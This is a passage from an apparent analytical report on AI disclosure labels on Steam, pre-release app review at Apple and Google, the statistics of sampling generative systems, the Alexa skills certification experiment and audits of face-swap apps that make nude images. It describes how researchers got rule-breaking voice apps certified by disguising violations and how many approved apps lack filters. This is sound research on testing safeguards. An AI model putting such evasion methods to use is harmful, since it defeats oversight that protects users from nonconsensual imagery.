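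Counts from two other databases are broadly similar to the Reddit count. GamesRadar+'s *Valve doesn't want to talk about it* reports yearly totals as of 1 December 2026 from SteamDB, an independent site that tracks Steam's catalogue. GaugeDB's *Steam games with AI disclosures* covers the catalogue back to 1997 and finds labels on 18,890 of 141,649 games, or 13.3%.

| Release year | SteamDB | GaugeDB | Reddit count |
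|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 12.0% (2,215 of 18,409) | 11.2% | 13.2% |
| 2025 | 22.1% (4,677 of 21,170) | 20.1% | 24.0% |
| 2026, part of year | 41.7% (12,311 of 29,554) | 41.0% | 40.1% |

The small differences probably reflect what each count includes. GaugeDB, for example, leaves out 9,368 games whose store pages it can't read, some because Steam requires people to sign in to see adult-only games.

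January 2024 is a poor starting point for measuring growth. Valve announced the label that month, so hardly any game released in January can have gone through the new survey. In fragwyz's data, the labelled share rose from about 1% to about 7% in February. By October 2026 the share had grown about sevenfold if measured from 7%, or twenty-ninefold if measured from 1.7%.

Labelled releases grew sevenfold and account for most of Steam's recent growth. SteamDB's figures show that releases without a label rose only from 16,194 in 2024 to 17,243 in the first eleven months of 2026, so labelled games made up about 90% of the increase in releases between those periods.

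All of these figures count declarations, which can rise or fall without any change in how developers use AI. Some developers do not declare their AI use, others added a label long after release, and the 2026 rewrite changed what developers have to declare. VGC cites an industry survey in which 52% of developers said that their companies used generative AI, compared with the 22% of 2025 releases that have a label. The gap does not measure dishonesty, because the survey covered companies rather than games and much of the use may not need a label.

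News outlets also garble the numbers when repeating them. VGC says nearly 8,000 games released in the first half of 2025 disclosed AI, but SteamDB lists only 4,677 for the whole year. Tom's Hardware gives 7,818, evidently the same figure, as the count for Steam's entire library.

The share of labels that concern content generated during play matters most for safety, and in the Reddit count it was only 3%. In the same count, 63% of disclosures mentioned art, 30% text or translation, 26% the store page or marketing, 21% music, 16% code and 7% voices. Many games fell into several categories, while 8% used AI solely for the store page.

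If the 3% share also holds for 2026, about 370 of that year's 12,311 labelled games had live-generated content. This is a rough estimate, because a ten-word disclosure can easily leave out a live feature. On that estimate, a parent who avoided every labelled game to avoid live AI would rule out about 32 games with only fixed AI content for each game with live-generated content.

Labels are also much rarer on popular games. Among the 2026 releases in the Reddit count, 47% of games with fewer than ten reviews disclosed AI use, compared with 14% of games with at least 1,000.

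### How players react

Players rate labelled games lower in most of the available data, but the size of the gap depends on the comparison. For the largest study, Bazzaz and Cooper collected 508,192 English-language reviews of games released between 2010 and 2025. They compared 5,970 games that carried a generative AI disclosure with 5,186 that players had tagged as using procedural generation, an older technique in which a program builds levels or worlds from rules designers wrote. Reviewers recommended the procedural games 86.3% of the time and the AI games 68.4%.

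The gap of 17.9 percentage points varied a lot by type of game:

- Among paid games it was 8 points (86.9% against 78.9%), and among free ones 33 points (83.1% against 50.1%).
- It was 8 points for games in early access, which developers sell while still working on them, and 21 points for finished games.
- In action games it was 27.5 points, but in simulations it was only 1.6.

Bazzaz and Cooper then used a regression to hold price, early access and time played constant. The odds that a reviewer recommended an AI game were still 37% lower, and lower again for free games.

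This does not establish that AI, or the label, put players off, because the model did not control for the games' budget or quality. The comparison group is also skewed toward well-rated games, because players apply the procedural tag themselves, often to genres in which they value the technique. An ordinary game without AI might also score below 86.3%.

Open hostility to AI appears to explain little of the gap. Only 4.7% of the reviews of AI games in the study mentioned AI. Just 49.5% of those reviews recommended the game, but leaving them out would raise the overall recommendation rate for AI games only from 68.4% to about 69.3%. The other reviewers may have disliked AI content without naming it, or they may have been playing weaker games.

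Bazzaz and Cooper also had three people sort 600 reviews that discussed AI, chosen to include more negative than positive ones. The most common complaint was that AI content looked careless. Some reviewers enjoyed a game but refused to recommend it, as a protest on behalf of artists. Others praised games in which AI was part of the play, such as open-ended conversation with characters. This last group is small, but it was responding to live-generated content, about which the overall figures provide almost no information.

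Labelled games do not look as bad when compared with ordinary games. In the Reddit count, among games with at least 50 reviews, labelled games averaged 77% positive reviews and unlabelled ones 83%. *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* finds no deficit in a smaller sample, where labelled games had a median of 85.9% positive reviews, about normal for the catalogue. Its first author, who co-founded a company that sells AI tools to game developers, discloses the conflict of interest. The result deserves some caution because of that conflict and because a median does not reflect a long tail of bad games.

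In *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam*, Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic (2026) asked whether negative reviews of labelled games contain more criticism of AI. They gathered 602 games from similar categories and kept those with at least 30 negative reviews, which left 70 labelled games and only 19 unlabelled ones. They counted words such as "AI-generated", "stolen" and "soulless". The rate was 22.26% for labelled games and 17.20% for unlabelled ones.

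They redrew the sample 10,000 times to see how much this depended on which games were in it. The difference of 5.07 points had a 95% confidence interval from −2.97 to 12.90, which includes zero, so the data are compatible with no difference and also with quite a large one. The word list adds noise because players called games lazy and soulless long before generative AI, which may be why the unlabelled games scored as high as 17%.

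The pattern is similar for sales. Digital Citizen's *Steam Games That Disclose AI Use May Sell Far Less* describes a study of nearly 10,000 games released between January and October 2025. The study, apparently Burton's in *AI Disclosure on Steam*, linked AI disclosures to fewer reviews, which serve as a rough proxy for sales because Steam does not publish most sales figures. fragwyz compared games released in the same month and found that labelled ones reached 100 reviews, or roughly 3,000 sales, about 55% as often as the rest.

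These gaps have at least three possible explanations, which could all be partly right. Developers with little money or skill may use AI more, in which case their games would have sold badly anyway. Players may dislike the AI content when they see it. Or the label itself may drive buyers away. Removing the label would help the developer only in the last case.

A better test would follow the same games before and after they added a label, which none of these studies did. Such a test is possible because some developers disclose late, but those who add a label after players complain would still make the result harder to interpret.

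The best evidence that disclosure itself harms the people who disclose comes from outside games. Bazzaz and Cooper cite thirteen experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed using AI for a task were trusted less than people who did not. People whose AI use was exposed by someone else were trusted even less. The subjects were not buying games, so the size of the effect on Steam is unknown.

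### The dispute over whether to label

The label's best-known opponent is Tim Sweeney, chief executive of Epic Games, whose store competes with Steam. In 2025 he argued that AI labels "make no sense" because developers will use AI in nearly all future games. By June 2026 he was calling them a "Scarlet Letter" and saying they made success much harder for developers (Koselke, 2026, *Epic Games boss calls Steam AI disclosures "really irresponsible of Valve"*). In October he compared the disclosures to "mandatory political essays" (McFerran, 2026, *Epic's Tim Sweeney Doesn't Think Gamers Have a Right to Know*).

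Sweeney's first argument has held up fairly well, since a notice that appears on 53% of new releases does little to narrow a buyer's choice. But this is at least as good a reason to make the label more detailed as to remove it, and Valve has already exempted the coding tools that are likely to become universal.

The argument that the label harms developers is harder to assess, because nobody has separated the label's effect on sales from the effect of the games' quality. If the label does reduce sales, it may be because some buyers care how a game was made, and those buyers would say the label is meant to let them act on that preference.

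Comparing these disclosures to political essays seems overdone, since the form asks what a game contains, but developers do seem to feel they have to defend themselves. fragwyz found minimising words such as "assist" or "supplementary" in 59% of the disclosures on successful AI games and 41% of those on games that sold poorly.

Many people in the industry disagree with Sweeney. The composer Joris de Man and the developer Mike Bithell replied that players should be told about AI use (The Dispute Index, *Tim Sweeney criticizes Steam's AI disclosure labels for games*, 2026). Other developers defended Valve's rule in GamesRadar+'s *Steam’s required AI disclosure is the right move*. PC Gamer reports that 88.4% of industry workers surveyed by the trade site GamesIndustry.biz wanted Valve to make developers declare any use of generative AI. Almost half of those surveyed disagreed with the January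 change, presumably because it let developers declare less.

During Steam's October 2026 festival of game demos, 松本 reports, Reddit users asked for a way to filter out games with AI content. Steam has no such filter, although a programmer released a browser extension in February that makes the AI disclosure notices easier to find. A Valve employee told developers in October that the company knew about the low-quality games in the festival and was considering solutions, but would rather improve shopping than restrict who can publish.

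### Labels as a safety control

This dispute is about artists' jobs, quality and fair competition, and hardly anyone in it is arguing about safety. The label suits those subjects because it describes how a developer made the game. A buyer worried about what an AI character might say to a child instead needs to know whether the game generates content live, what the system refuses to do and how often it fails.

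A buyer can answer the first of these questions from the label if the developer mentions the live feature. Valve publishes much of what developers tell it, so the label may also describe the developer's guardrails, but the buyer has only the developer's promise, which outsiders can't verify.

The better labels that researchers usually propose would not change this much. According to Bazzaz and Cooper's summary, Yihan Zhang used software to group 584 disclosure statements by topic, then read selected ones closely. The most common topics were voices, visual assets, translation and help with development work. Zhang found that Valve enforced no standard of scope, format or detail, and warned of "ethics bluewashing", in which a company adopts ethical rules mainly for appearance. Bazzaz and Cooper want developers to specify which assets AI made, what people did to check them and why the developer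 used AI. Those details would help someone who objects to AI art, but a parent would learn very little from them about a chatbot.

The missing filter matters for safety because the AI label helps only customers who scroll down to it and understand it. Developers' answers about violence and sex, by contrast, affect what each customer sees on Steam even if nobody reads them. Valve already asks about live generation in a separate question, so it could let customers block games that use it without affecting the other 97% of labelled games.

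Any penalty attached to the label also gives developers a reason not to disclose, because a developer who says nothing loses out only if somebody notices. Bazzaz and Cooper describe reviewers who checked disclosures against the game itself and archived store pages. One developer had admitted using AI only for "references and sources of inspiration", but a reviewer pointed to hands with three fingers. According to WN Hub, 11 Bit Studios faced a backlash and promised changes after players learned that it had not disclosed AI-generated text in *The Alters*.

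Policing by players works best where the safety risk is lowest. Anyone can spot AI-generated art when a hand has the wrong number of fingers. Players can also usually tell that a character who answers whatever they type is running on AI, so a developer would struggle to hide that. But they can't tell that a safety filter is missing until the AI produces something a filter might have blocked.

Valve could give developers more reason to disclose AI use by punishing false or missing labels. PRV's *New rules for AI-generated games on the STEAM platform*, a 2024 interview on the Swedish patent office's website, says that developers who break the AI rules risk removal from Steam. But there is no well-documented case of Valve removing a game, or otherwise penalising its developer, over a false or missing AI label. 80 Level says that Valve often fails to require disclosure even when players can plainly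 see the AI content. Valve may deal with such cases privately, and the burst of late labels around January 2026 would fit warnings to developers. But a penalty that other developers never hear about is unlikely to deter them.

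## Review before release

Apple and Google use software and staff to check an app before anyone can download it, so they don't have to rely entirely on what the developer tells them. This review can catch a crash, a copied product or a simple game that requests access to health data. It is much less suited to a system that can answer differently each time someone uses it.

### An app's passage through review

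When a company submits a photo editor that sends users' pictures to an image model on a remote server, Apple first examines the app with software. MacRumors' *Apple Rejected Approximately 35% of Apps Submitted to App Store* (2021), based on documents from a lawsuit, describes two kinds of automated analysis. Static analysis covers the app's size, keywords, description, in-app purchases and entitlements (its permissions to use parts of the phone). For dynamic analysis, Apple's software runs the app and records how much battery it uses, which files it opens and whether it asks for the camera or microphone. 9to5Mac reports that Apple also compares each submission with existing apps to find scams and copies.

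A human reviewer then opens the app. According to the *Epic v. Apple order* (2021), a US court ruling on Apple's control of iPhone software, the reviewer confirms that the app matches its marketing description and that its entitlements are reasonable for what it does. A tic-tac-toe game may fail because it requests camera access. The photo editor and a nudification app both have an obvious reason to request access to photos, so the reviewer can't use this check to tell them apart.

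The reviewer can also look for safeguards that Apple requires. According to *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery* (Rijo, 2026), Apple's rule on user-generated content has named AI content creation apps since 16 October 2026. These apps need a filter for objectionable material, a way to report offensive content, a way to block abusive users, and published contact details. A reviewer can find the last three by looking through the app, but has to try prohibited requests to learn whether the filter works.

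If the reviewer rejects the app, the company can fix the problem and resubmit, or appeal. Trystan Kosmynka, a senior director of Apple's review team, testified in 2021 that developers appealed fewer than 1% of rejections and that Apple usually upheld the original decision, according to iMore's *Apple says less than 1% of app rejections appealed by developers*. The low appeal rate could mean that most rejections are correct, or that developers find it quicker to change something and try again. In 2025 Apple approved 387,087 submissions after an earlier rejection. EU law requires Apple to run a complaints system for developers. Apple received 48 complaints in the year to July 2025 and took an average of about four days to process them, according to its *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system*.

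Apple's contract also requires developers to submit every bug fix and new version for review, and Apple rejected nearly 800,000 updates in 2025. Changes that developers make on their own servers still don't go through review.

According to the court order, Apple committed to finishing half of all reviews within 24 hours and 90% within 48, and it claimed to be completing 96% within 24 hours. One developer's testimony suggested that the real figures were worse, but the trial did not explore the point.

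Before a developer submits an app, Google's developer website runs pre-review checks for common faults, such as broken links to privacy policies and improper use of permissions. Google says it runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes and continues to check apps afterwards, but it doesn't say how many of those checks concern the output of an AI model. Google may also ask how a developer has tested an AI feature, and *Enabling safe AI experiences on Google Play* (Sharma, 2024) advises developers to keep records so they can answer. A reviewer could learn far more from such records than from a few minutes with the app, although the developer decides what to test and record.

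### The yearly figures

The latest full-year figures come from Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* and from a post by Google (2026):

| 2025 | Apple's App Store | Google Play |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions reviewed | 9,100,620 | Not given |
| Submissions rejected, or apps blocked | 2,093,244 | Over 1.75 million |
| Developer accounts terminated or banned | 193,035 | Over 80,000 |

The columns are not directly comparable. Apple counts submissions, so one app that fails three times adds three rejections, while Google counts the policy-violating apps it blocked from publication. Without Google's total number of submissions, nobody outside the company can calculate its rejection rate.

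Apple's rejection rate was 23% in 2025, down from 25% in 2024 and 36% in 2019. Annual submissions nearly doubled between 2019 and 2025, from 4.8 million to 9.1 million. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) attributes a recent surge to AI development tools and says that review has "seamlessly scaled" to handle it. The falling rate could reflect better submissions, more lenient reviewers or a different mix of new apps and updates.

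Apple rejected 151,159 submissions for safety reasons, about 7% of all those it rejected, and 1,354,418 for performance, a category that includes crashes and unfinished apps. It also reports 443,000 rejections for privacy violations and 22,000 for hidden or undocumented features. A submission that breaks several rules can appear in more than one category. Apple doesn't give a separate figure for generative AI.

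The account terminations are even less informative about AI. Apple terminated 192,702 of the 193,035 accounts for fraud and the other 333 for breaches of export controls. Some of the fraud cases may have involved disguised nudification apps, but Apple's categories don't show how many.

### Why rejections do not measure misses

A rejection count includes prohibited apps that reviewers caught and acceptable apps they rejected by mistake. It leaves out the prohibited apps they approved, which can harm users. In a hypothetical example, one store receives 1,000 prohibited apps and rejects 900, while another receives 10,000 and rejects 5,000. The second store can announce more than five times as many rejections, although it catches only half of the prohibited apps and approves 50 times as many.

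In a footnote to the *Epic v. Apple order*, the judge wrote that the overall rejection rates both sides had cited show "nothing about the error rate", because Apple may approve or reject an app for good or bad reasons.

Apple and Google both presented their recent counts as signs of success, although Apple's rose and Google's fell. Apple's rejections rose by 8% between 2024 and 2025, which Apple presented as evidence of its protections. TechSpot's *AI-powered defenses help Google shield Android users* reports that the number of apps Google blocked fell by about a quarter, from 2.36 million to 1.75 million, and that its account bans fell from 158,000 to 80,000. Google said its defences were deterring bad actors from trying, according to Engadget's *Google Play used AI to help block 1.75 million bad apps*. Deterrence may explain the fall, but the number of blocked apps would also fall if developers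 fixed more faults after the pre-review checks or if reviewers missed more violations.

To count the violating apps that review misses, a store has to look among the apps it approved. It could test a random sample much more thoroughly than usual, or have its own staff submit apps with known violations and count how many pass. Later removals reveal only the misses that someone has found, such as the nearly 59,000 apps that Apple removed in 2025 for bait-and-switch fraud.

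### Reviewers and minutes: evidence from the Epic trial

Most public information about Apple's review capacity dates from 2021, when Epic Games took Apple to trial over its control of app distribution and payments. Apple then had about 500 human reviewers for about 100,000 submissions a week. That is about 200 submissions per reviewer, or about 12 minutes each in a 40-hour week.

The 12-minute figure is an average calculated from staffing, not from timed reviews. Cult of Mac reports that Epic's lawyer cited an email in which Kosmynka noted that many reviewers worked 10-hour days. If reviewers worked five such days a week, the average would rise to 15 minutes.

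Apple's app reviewers probably have less time for each submission than they used to. In *The Mythical App Store Reviewer Month*, the developer Jeff Johnson used Apple's 2024 figures of over 130,000 submissions a week and fewer than 500 reviewers. At 500 reviewers, each would have handled about 260 submissions a week, at roughly nine minutes each. Apple's 2025 total averages 175,000 a week, so if it still had 500 reviewers, each submission would get about seven minutes. Better software may let reviewers do more in that time, especially for a minor update to a familiar app. Johnson doubts that hiring more reviewers would solve the problem, and argues in a passage quoted by Pixel Envy that the amount of available labour is a poor measure of effective curation.

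The trial also produced a rare estimate of accuracy when Apple's former head of app review testified that the error rate was around 15% in 2015, which the judge called "relatively small". The order does not define the rate, so it could include good apps that reviewers wrongly rejected. iMore's *Internal docs reveal project 'Columbus', Apple's huge push to improve App Review* reports that Apple began a project that same year to automate a process it described in its own documents as "manual and slow". The 2015 figure therefore can't be used to estimate how many unsafe AI apps get through today.

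Epic's lawyers pointed to failures, including a school-shooting game whose approval left Kosmynka "dumbfounded". The judge accepted that the process was imperfect but found that human review still helped. Reviewers could spot malicious software posing as a popular app, and had found threats and hidden features that automated tools missed. They could also judge context, for example that nudity may be appropriate in a medical app. The judge thought Epic's examples showed little without a comparison to a store with no review. This is a fair objection to any list of bad apps, including nudification apps, though such a list is enough to show that review is unreliable.

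### Sampling a system that can say anything

A reviewer who can't inspect an AI model has to judge it from a sample of its replies. Let *p* be the violation rate per prompt and *n* the number of test prompts. One prompt gets an acceptable reply with probability 1 − *p*. If the prompts are independent, all *n* get acceptable replies with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one violation is therefore

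1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a chatbot breaks the rules once in a thousand prompts, a reviewer who tries 50 prompts has about a 5% chance of seeing a violation, and will most likely approve the chatbot. The reviewer would need to try about 3,000 prompts for a 95% chance. If users send the chatbot a million prompts a day, it will produce about 1,000 violations daily.

| Violation rate per prompt | Chance that 50 prompts reveal a violation | Prompts needed for a 95% chance | Violations per million prompts |
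|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99.5% | 29 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 39% | 299 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | about 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | about 30,000 | 100 |

A reviewer who sent a prompt every 15 seconds would send 48 in 12 minutes and would need twelve and a half hours to send 3,000. Brief human testing can therefore find frequent violations but is nearly useless for finding rare ones, which still add up to a lot of harm in a popular app.

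If a reviewer tests 50 prompts and finds no violations, they can be 95% confident only that the violation rate is below about 5.8%. At a million prompts a day, the app could still produce up to about 58,000 violations daily.

If reviewers test with enough prompts, almost any generative system will break a rule, so a store that rejected every app after a single violation would have very few AI apps. The store would have to decide what rate of violations to accept, and would probably set a much lower limit for sexual content involving children than for swearing.

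### When one test is enough

This arithmetic is no excuse for approving an app that has no safeguard. If an app will undress the person in any photo a user uploads, *p* is close to 1 and a single test is enough. Even if the app failed to respond one time in ten, two attempts would expose it 99% of the time.

If such an app passes review, perhaps nobody tried the prohibited request, the feature was unavailable during review, or a reviewer saw the result and approved the app anyway. It is unlikely that reviewers tried the request and happened to get only acceptable results. Reviewers can reduce the legal risk of trying the request by using an AI-generated photo of an adult who does not exist, as the Tech Transparency Project did.

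### What breaks the independence assumption

The formula assumes that every prompt has the same chance of producing a violation and that one result doesn't affect the next. Real tests can depart from this in several ways.

A reviewer's prompts may be too similar to reveal a violation. Suppose a chatbot always breaks the rules on one of 100 topics and never on the other 99. A reviewer who sends one prompt on each of 50 randomly chosen topics has a 50% chance of finding the violation. If all 50 prompts are about one randomly chosen topic, the chance is only 1%, because the last 49 prompts add nothing.

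Test results within a conversation can also depend on each other. A chatbot's replies depend partly on earlier messages, so it may accept a request after an hour of romantic role play that it would refuse in a new chat. A reviewer who sends 50 requests, each in a new chat, would miss this behaviour. Sending all 50 in one conversation might reveal it, but they would not be independent tests.

A user who wants prohibited content will rephrase a request until something works and may then share the wording, so the violation rate among real users can be much higher than in a test with ordinary questions. Reviewers can save far more time by concentrating on known weaknesses than by typing faster. If a certain kind of request succeeds 20% of the time, 14 prompts of that kind give a 95% chance of finding a violation.

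Finally, a result applies only to the system as the developer had configured it on the day of the test.

### The Alexa experiment

The most direct test of whether reviewers catch software that breaks the rules involved "skills", the voice apps for Amazon's Alexa assistant, several years before chatbots became common in app stores. Like an embedded AI system, a skill can run on the developer's own server, so Amazon may have no code to inspect. The researchers wrote the skills' replies in advance, which should have made the skills easier to check than a generative system.

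For *Dangerous Skills Got Certified* (2020), Cheng, Wilson and colleagues submitted 234 skills to Amazon between April 2019 and July 2020, all designed to break its rules. They also submitted 381 voice apps to Google Assistant. Each app violated one of 55 policies on topics such as hate speech, advertising and collecting personal information from children. Five security researchers confirmed that each app contained a violation.

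The researchers made most of the violations easy to find. Some apps gave a single reply and closed, while others asked for personal information in their opening sentence. To protect testers and users, the apps gave a spoken warning before the most harmful material. The researchers removed the prohibited content once an app passed review, and checked usage data to make sure no real users had been affected.

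| Platform and category | Submitted | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa, general | 115 | 115 (100%) |
| Alexa, children | 119 | 119 (100%) |
| Google Assistant, general | 201 | 104 (52%) |
| Google Assistant, children | 180 | 44 (24%) |

The 100% figure for Alexa includes skills that passed only after resubmission. Amazon certified 193 of the 234 skills (82%) at the first attempt and rejected 41, 32 for privacy problems and nine for faults in the user interface. The researchers then altered the rejected skills to make the violations harder to find, and all of them passed, 38 at the second attempt. They used the same technique on Google's platform but still failed to get 233 apps approved. Some of the Alexa submissions were copies of earlier ones, sent to test whether Amazon's decisions were consistent, so Amazon judged fewer than 234 different skills.

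Those decisions were not very consistent. Amazon's team rejected one skill containing hate speech twice, first citing a rule for all skills and then a rule for children's skills, but approved it the third time with the same content. The researchers also submitted 20 skills from one account within ten minutes, each breaking a different rule, and Amazon approved all of them that day.

Cheng and colleagues concluded that testers usually listened to fewer than three replies. If one reply in five broke the rules, a tester who heard three would hear no violation about half the time. But Amazon also approved skills whose first reply broke the rules, so some testers must have overlooked what they heard or not listened at all.

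Amazon also relied heavily on developers' self-declarations. It rejected skills when the researchers admitted a violation on the compliance form, but was very likely to approve them when the researchers denied it. One children's skill asked for the user's full name although its form said it collected no personal information. Amazon approved the skill even though its database contained full names entered during certification.

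Amazon told the researchers that it had introduced additional certification checks and appreciated their work. Google said it would keep improving its processes.

There seems to be no published repeat of the experiment, so it is unclear how much Amazon's new checks helped. Later studies approached the subject differently:

- *Hey Alexa, is this skill safe* (2021) found that a developer could publish a skill under any company's name and change its code after approval.
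- Seymour, Coté and Such (2022), in *When It's Not Worth the Paper It's Written On*, argued that Amazon and Google could not certify voice apps properly while the code ran on developers' servers.
- *SkillScanner* (2023) describes a tool that finds violations in a skill's code before submission. Among 93 skills that were also in Amazon's store, it flagged 14 for a missing privacy policy or an invalid name, but the published versions no longer had these faults. This may mean that certification catches simple errors of form, although developers could have corrected them unprompted.

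The experiment is too old and too different from phone app review to give a failure rate for today's stores. It still shows the risk when reviewers check only a few replies from a remote server and rely on the developer's form for the rest.

Seymour and colleagues also suggested, as a remedy, that developers give the platform a map of a voice app's states so that software could visit every one. An ordinary voice app has a limited number of states, such as waiting for the user to guess heads or tails, and fixed ways to move between them. Generative systems are harder to certify because a language model has no such map. The user can type anything, and the model composes a new reply.

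### Reviewing apps with language models

Google and Apple both now use AI in app review. According to Sharma, by June 2024 Google was using language models to read large amounts of text in app submissions and flag problems such as sexual content and hate speech for human reviewers. In 2025, Google added its latest generative models to help reviewers find complex malicious patterns faster. Apple uses AI to detect malicious patterns, compare apps with one another and flag suspicious changes in updates.

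These tools should be good at finding violations already present in a submission. A language model can read the full script of a game, which no reviewer could do in 12 minutes, or notice that an app's description promises to remove people's clothes. But it can't check the replies that the app's own AI will write after release.

A store could test those replies by having one language model send prompts to the app and another judge the results. Researchers have already automated conversations with simpler systems. According to Cheng and colleagues, a tool called SkillExplorer tested 28,904 Alexa skills and a smaller number of Google's voice apps, and found more than 1,000 in total that requested personal information without following the platforms' rules. *SkillDetective* (2022), by Young, Liao and colleagues, describes a similar tool that looks for a wider range of policy violations.

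At five seconds per exchange, software could send 3,000 prompts in a little over four hours. The second model would make some mistakes in judging the replies. If the app's true violation rate were one in a thousand, the 3,000 replies would contain about three violations. If the second model wrongly flagged 1% of harmless replies, it would add about 30 false alarms, so a person would have to read only about 33 replies. The store would also need to agree with the developer on who pays for the app's replies, and the prompts would have to vary enough to avoid testing the same weakness 3,000 times. Neither Apple's nor Google's account of its AI tools mentions this kind of testing.

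Neither company provides much evidence that its current tools make review more accurate. Google says AI helps its reviewers work faster, and Apple says AI helps its reviewers concentrate on the cases that matter most. Both report large totals of blocked apps, but neither says what share of prohibited apps its reviewers catch, how often they reject an app by mistake, or how those rates changed after the company introduced AI.

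Nudification apps were still available in Apple's and Google's stores in 2026, so the review tools do not catch everything. Outsiders don't know how many of these apps reviewers blocked, so they can't tell whether the ones that got through were rare exceptions or the majority. Apple and Google could find out by repeating the Alexa experiment on their own review processes, with staff submitting harmless test versions of prohibited apps through ordinary developer accounts.

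## What independent tests find in approved apps

In 2025 and 2026, several groups of outside researchers downloaded apps that Apple and Google had approved and sent the apps prohibited requests. Most groups tested whether the apps would make fake sexual images of real people, and a few tested how chatbots answer users who talk about suicide.

### The face-swap audit

*Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026) reports the most systematic test of image apps. A face-swap app puts the face from one photo onto the body in another. Developers advertise these apps for jokes and memes, but the apps can also produce a fake nude if the second photo shows a naked body and no safeguard stops the swap.

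The researchers searched both stores with a single keyword and collected 210 apps from each. They excluded 265 of the 420, leaving 155. Of the excluded apps, 82 had no face-swap feature, 50 could swap a face only into pictures the developer supplied, and 33 worked only on videos, live camera images or group photos. Another 43 had disappeared from their store addresses before testing, 38 did not work properly, and 19 were not in English or would not run on the test devices.

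The researchers behaved like ordinary users and did not try to defeat any filter. They prepared four pairs of AI-generated images, each with a clothed person and a naked body. The pairs covered a woman and a man with light skin, and a woman and a man with dark skin. They paid up to $20 if an app charged for the feature. If an app returned a vague error, they retried with clothed images, and if that swap worked, they counted the earlier failure as a refusal.

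| Result | Apple's App Store | Google Play | Both stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (made all four nude images) | 68 (80.0%) | 41 (58.6%) | 109 (70.3%) |
| Partly safe (made some, refused others) | 7 (8.2%) | 9 (12.9%) | 16 (10.3%) |
| Safe (refused all four) | 10 (11.8%) | 20 (28.6%) | 30 (19.4%) |
| Apps tested | 85 | 70 | 155 |

The "unsafe" result is the most reliable of the three. A filter that blocked even half of such images would let all four through only about 6% of the time, so most of the 109 apps probably had no working filter. The "safe" result is less reliable, because a filter that missed one nude image in five would still block all four about 41% of the time. The count of 30 safe apps is therefore best read as a maximum.

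Of the 16 partly safe apps, eight failed only on images of people with dark skin, three only on images of people with light skin, and five on a mixture. Daffalla and colleagues connect this with earlier findings of skin-tone bias in software that detects deepfakes. The pattern is worrying, but the numbers are tiny. If skin tone made no difference, a split at least as uneven as eight to three would still occur about 23% of the time. The test also used only one pair of images for each combination of sex and skin tone, so a filter might have reacted to the pose or the lighting. A test with a few dozen images for each combination would settle the question.

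Zeng told Indicator that the scale of the problem was "pretty surprising" but the reasons for it were less so. The AI models these apps use were not designed to avoid this use, and neither the developers nor the stores were taking the necessary precautions. Most developers could take these precautions fairly easily. Of the 98 apps whose privacy policies discussed face data, 81 processed it on remote servers, where a developer can add a filter without submitting a new version of the app.

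### Clues on the store page

Daffalla and colleagues also looked for signs that would let a store's staff spot the unsafe apps without testing them, and found hardly any.

None of the apps' descriptions mentioned nudification. Many encouraged users to swap faces with celebrities or friends, but the researchers found no significant link between what a description promoted and how the app behaved. Terms of service were no better a guide, since a third of the unsafe apps banned sexually explicit content in theirs, as did 37% of the safe ones. Some apps warned users not to upload explicit material but completed the swap anyway.

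Popular apps were not reliably safer either. The most popular app in each store was only partly safe. The researchers measured popularity by the number of ratings on Apple's store and the number of installs on Google Play, and found no significant relationship with safety on either. The Google Play data show almost no sign of one. The Apple result is less clear, because the reported statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, and the analysis covered only 65 of the 85 apps. A larger sample might well show a relationship there.

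Users had to pay for face swaps in 61 of the 109 unsafe apps (56%) but in only nine of the 30 safe ones (30%). Charging does not reliably identify an unsafe app, but a tester who used only free features would have missed more than half of the unsafe apps.

Trying prohibited requests seems to be the only reliable way to find out whether an app refuses them, and it is cheap. The researchers spent $1,057 on subscriptions for the whole study. They recommend that stores regularly test a sample of apps that generate or edit images. They also want lawmakers to protect people who do such tests in good faith.

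### Why the iPhone apps did worse

The gap between the stores was 21 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 36. The researchers' test of all three outcomes gave p = 0.012, so chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large. That calculation treats every app as independent, but some developers publish the same app in both stores and may publish several similar ones.

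Daffalla and colleagues suggest that policy may explain the difference. Google required generative AI apps to prevent prohibited content, while Apple had no specific rule of this kind when they did their tests. They published in May 2026, five months before Apple tightened its guidelines, so the 80% figure describes apps that Apple admitted under its old rules. Their suggestion is reasonable, since developers who have to promise a filter are more likely to build one. But 41 of the 70 Android apps had no effective filter despite Google's rule, so the rule can't have had much effect by itself.

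Other evidence doesn't show the same gap. In April 2026 the Tech Transparency Project tested the top ten results for each of seven searches in both stores. It found that 18 of 46 apps from Apple (39%) and 20 of 49 from Google (41%) could undress women or show them in scanty clothing. This doesn't refute the audit, because the samples included photo editors and video generators as well as face-swap apps, and the group counted bikini images. But it suggests that any advantage Google has is limited to certain kinds of app or to full nudity. In the group's January survey, one app's iPhone version refused a request for nudity that its Android version carried out, the opposite of what the policy explanation would predict.

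There are at least three rival explanations:

- **Different developers.** The Android developers were spread across many countries, with the most in India and China and only three in the United States. Apple's store did not show where developers were based, so the researchers could not check whether the two groups were alike.
- **Different apps.** Each store ranks search results in its own way. The same keyword may bring up established companies in one store and hastily made copies in the other.
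- **Different exclusions.** Of the apps that vanished before testing, 27 came from Google Play and 16 from Apple's store. If Google had been removing unsafe apps faster, those left to test would look safer. In the extreme case where all 43 were testable and unsafe, the failure rates would be 83% for Apple and 70% for Google, and the gap would shrink to 13 points. The researchers did not know why the apps had gone.

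The third explanation would still give Google credit for enforcement, but for removing bad apps rather than persuading developers to build filters.

Comparing apps that the same developer publishes in both stores would address most of these problems. If the Android versions refused more often than the iPhone versions, the developer's country or general competence could not explain the difference. Repeating the audit after October 2026 would also help. If written rules matter, the share of unsafe apps should have fallen further on Apple's store than on Google's, though some of the fall might come from the publicity around nudification apps that autumn rather than the new rule.

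### The January survey

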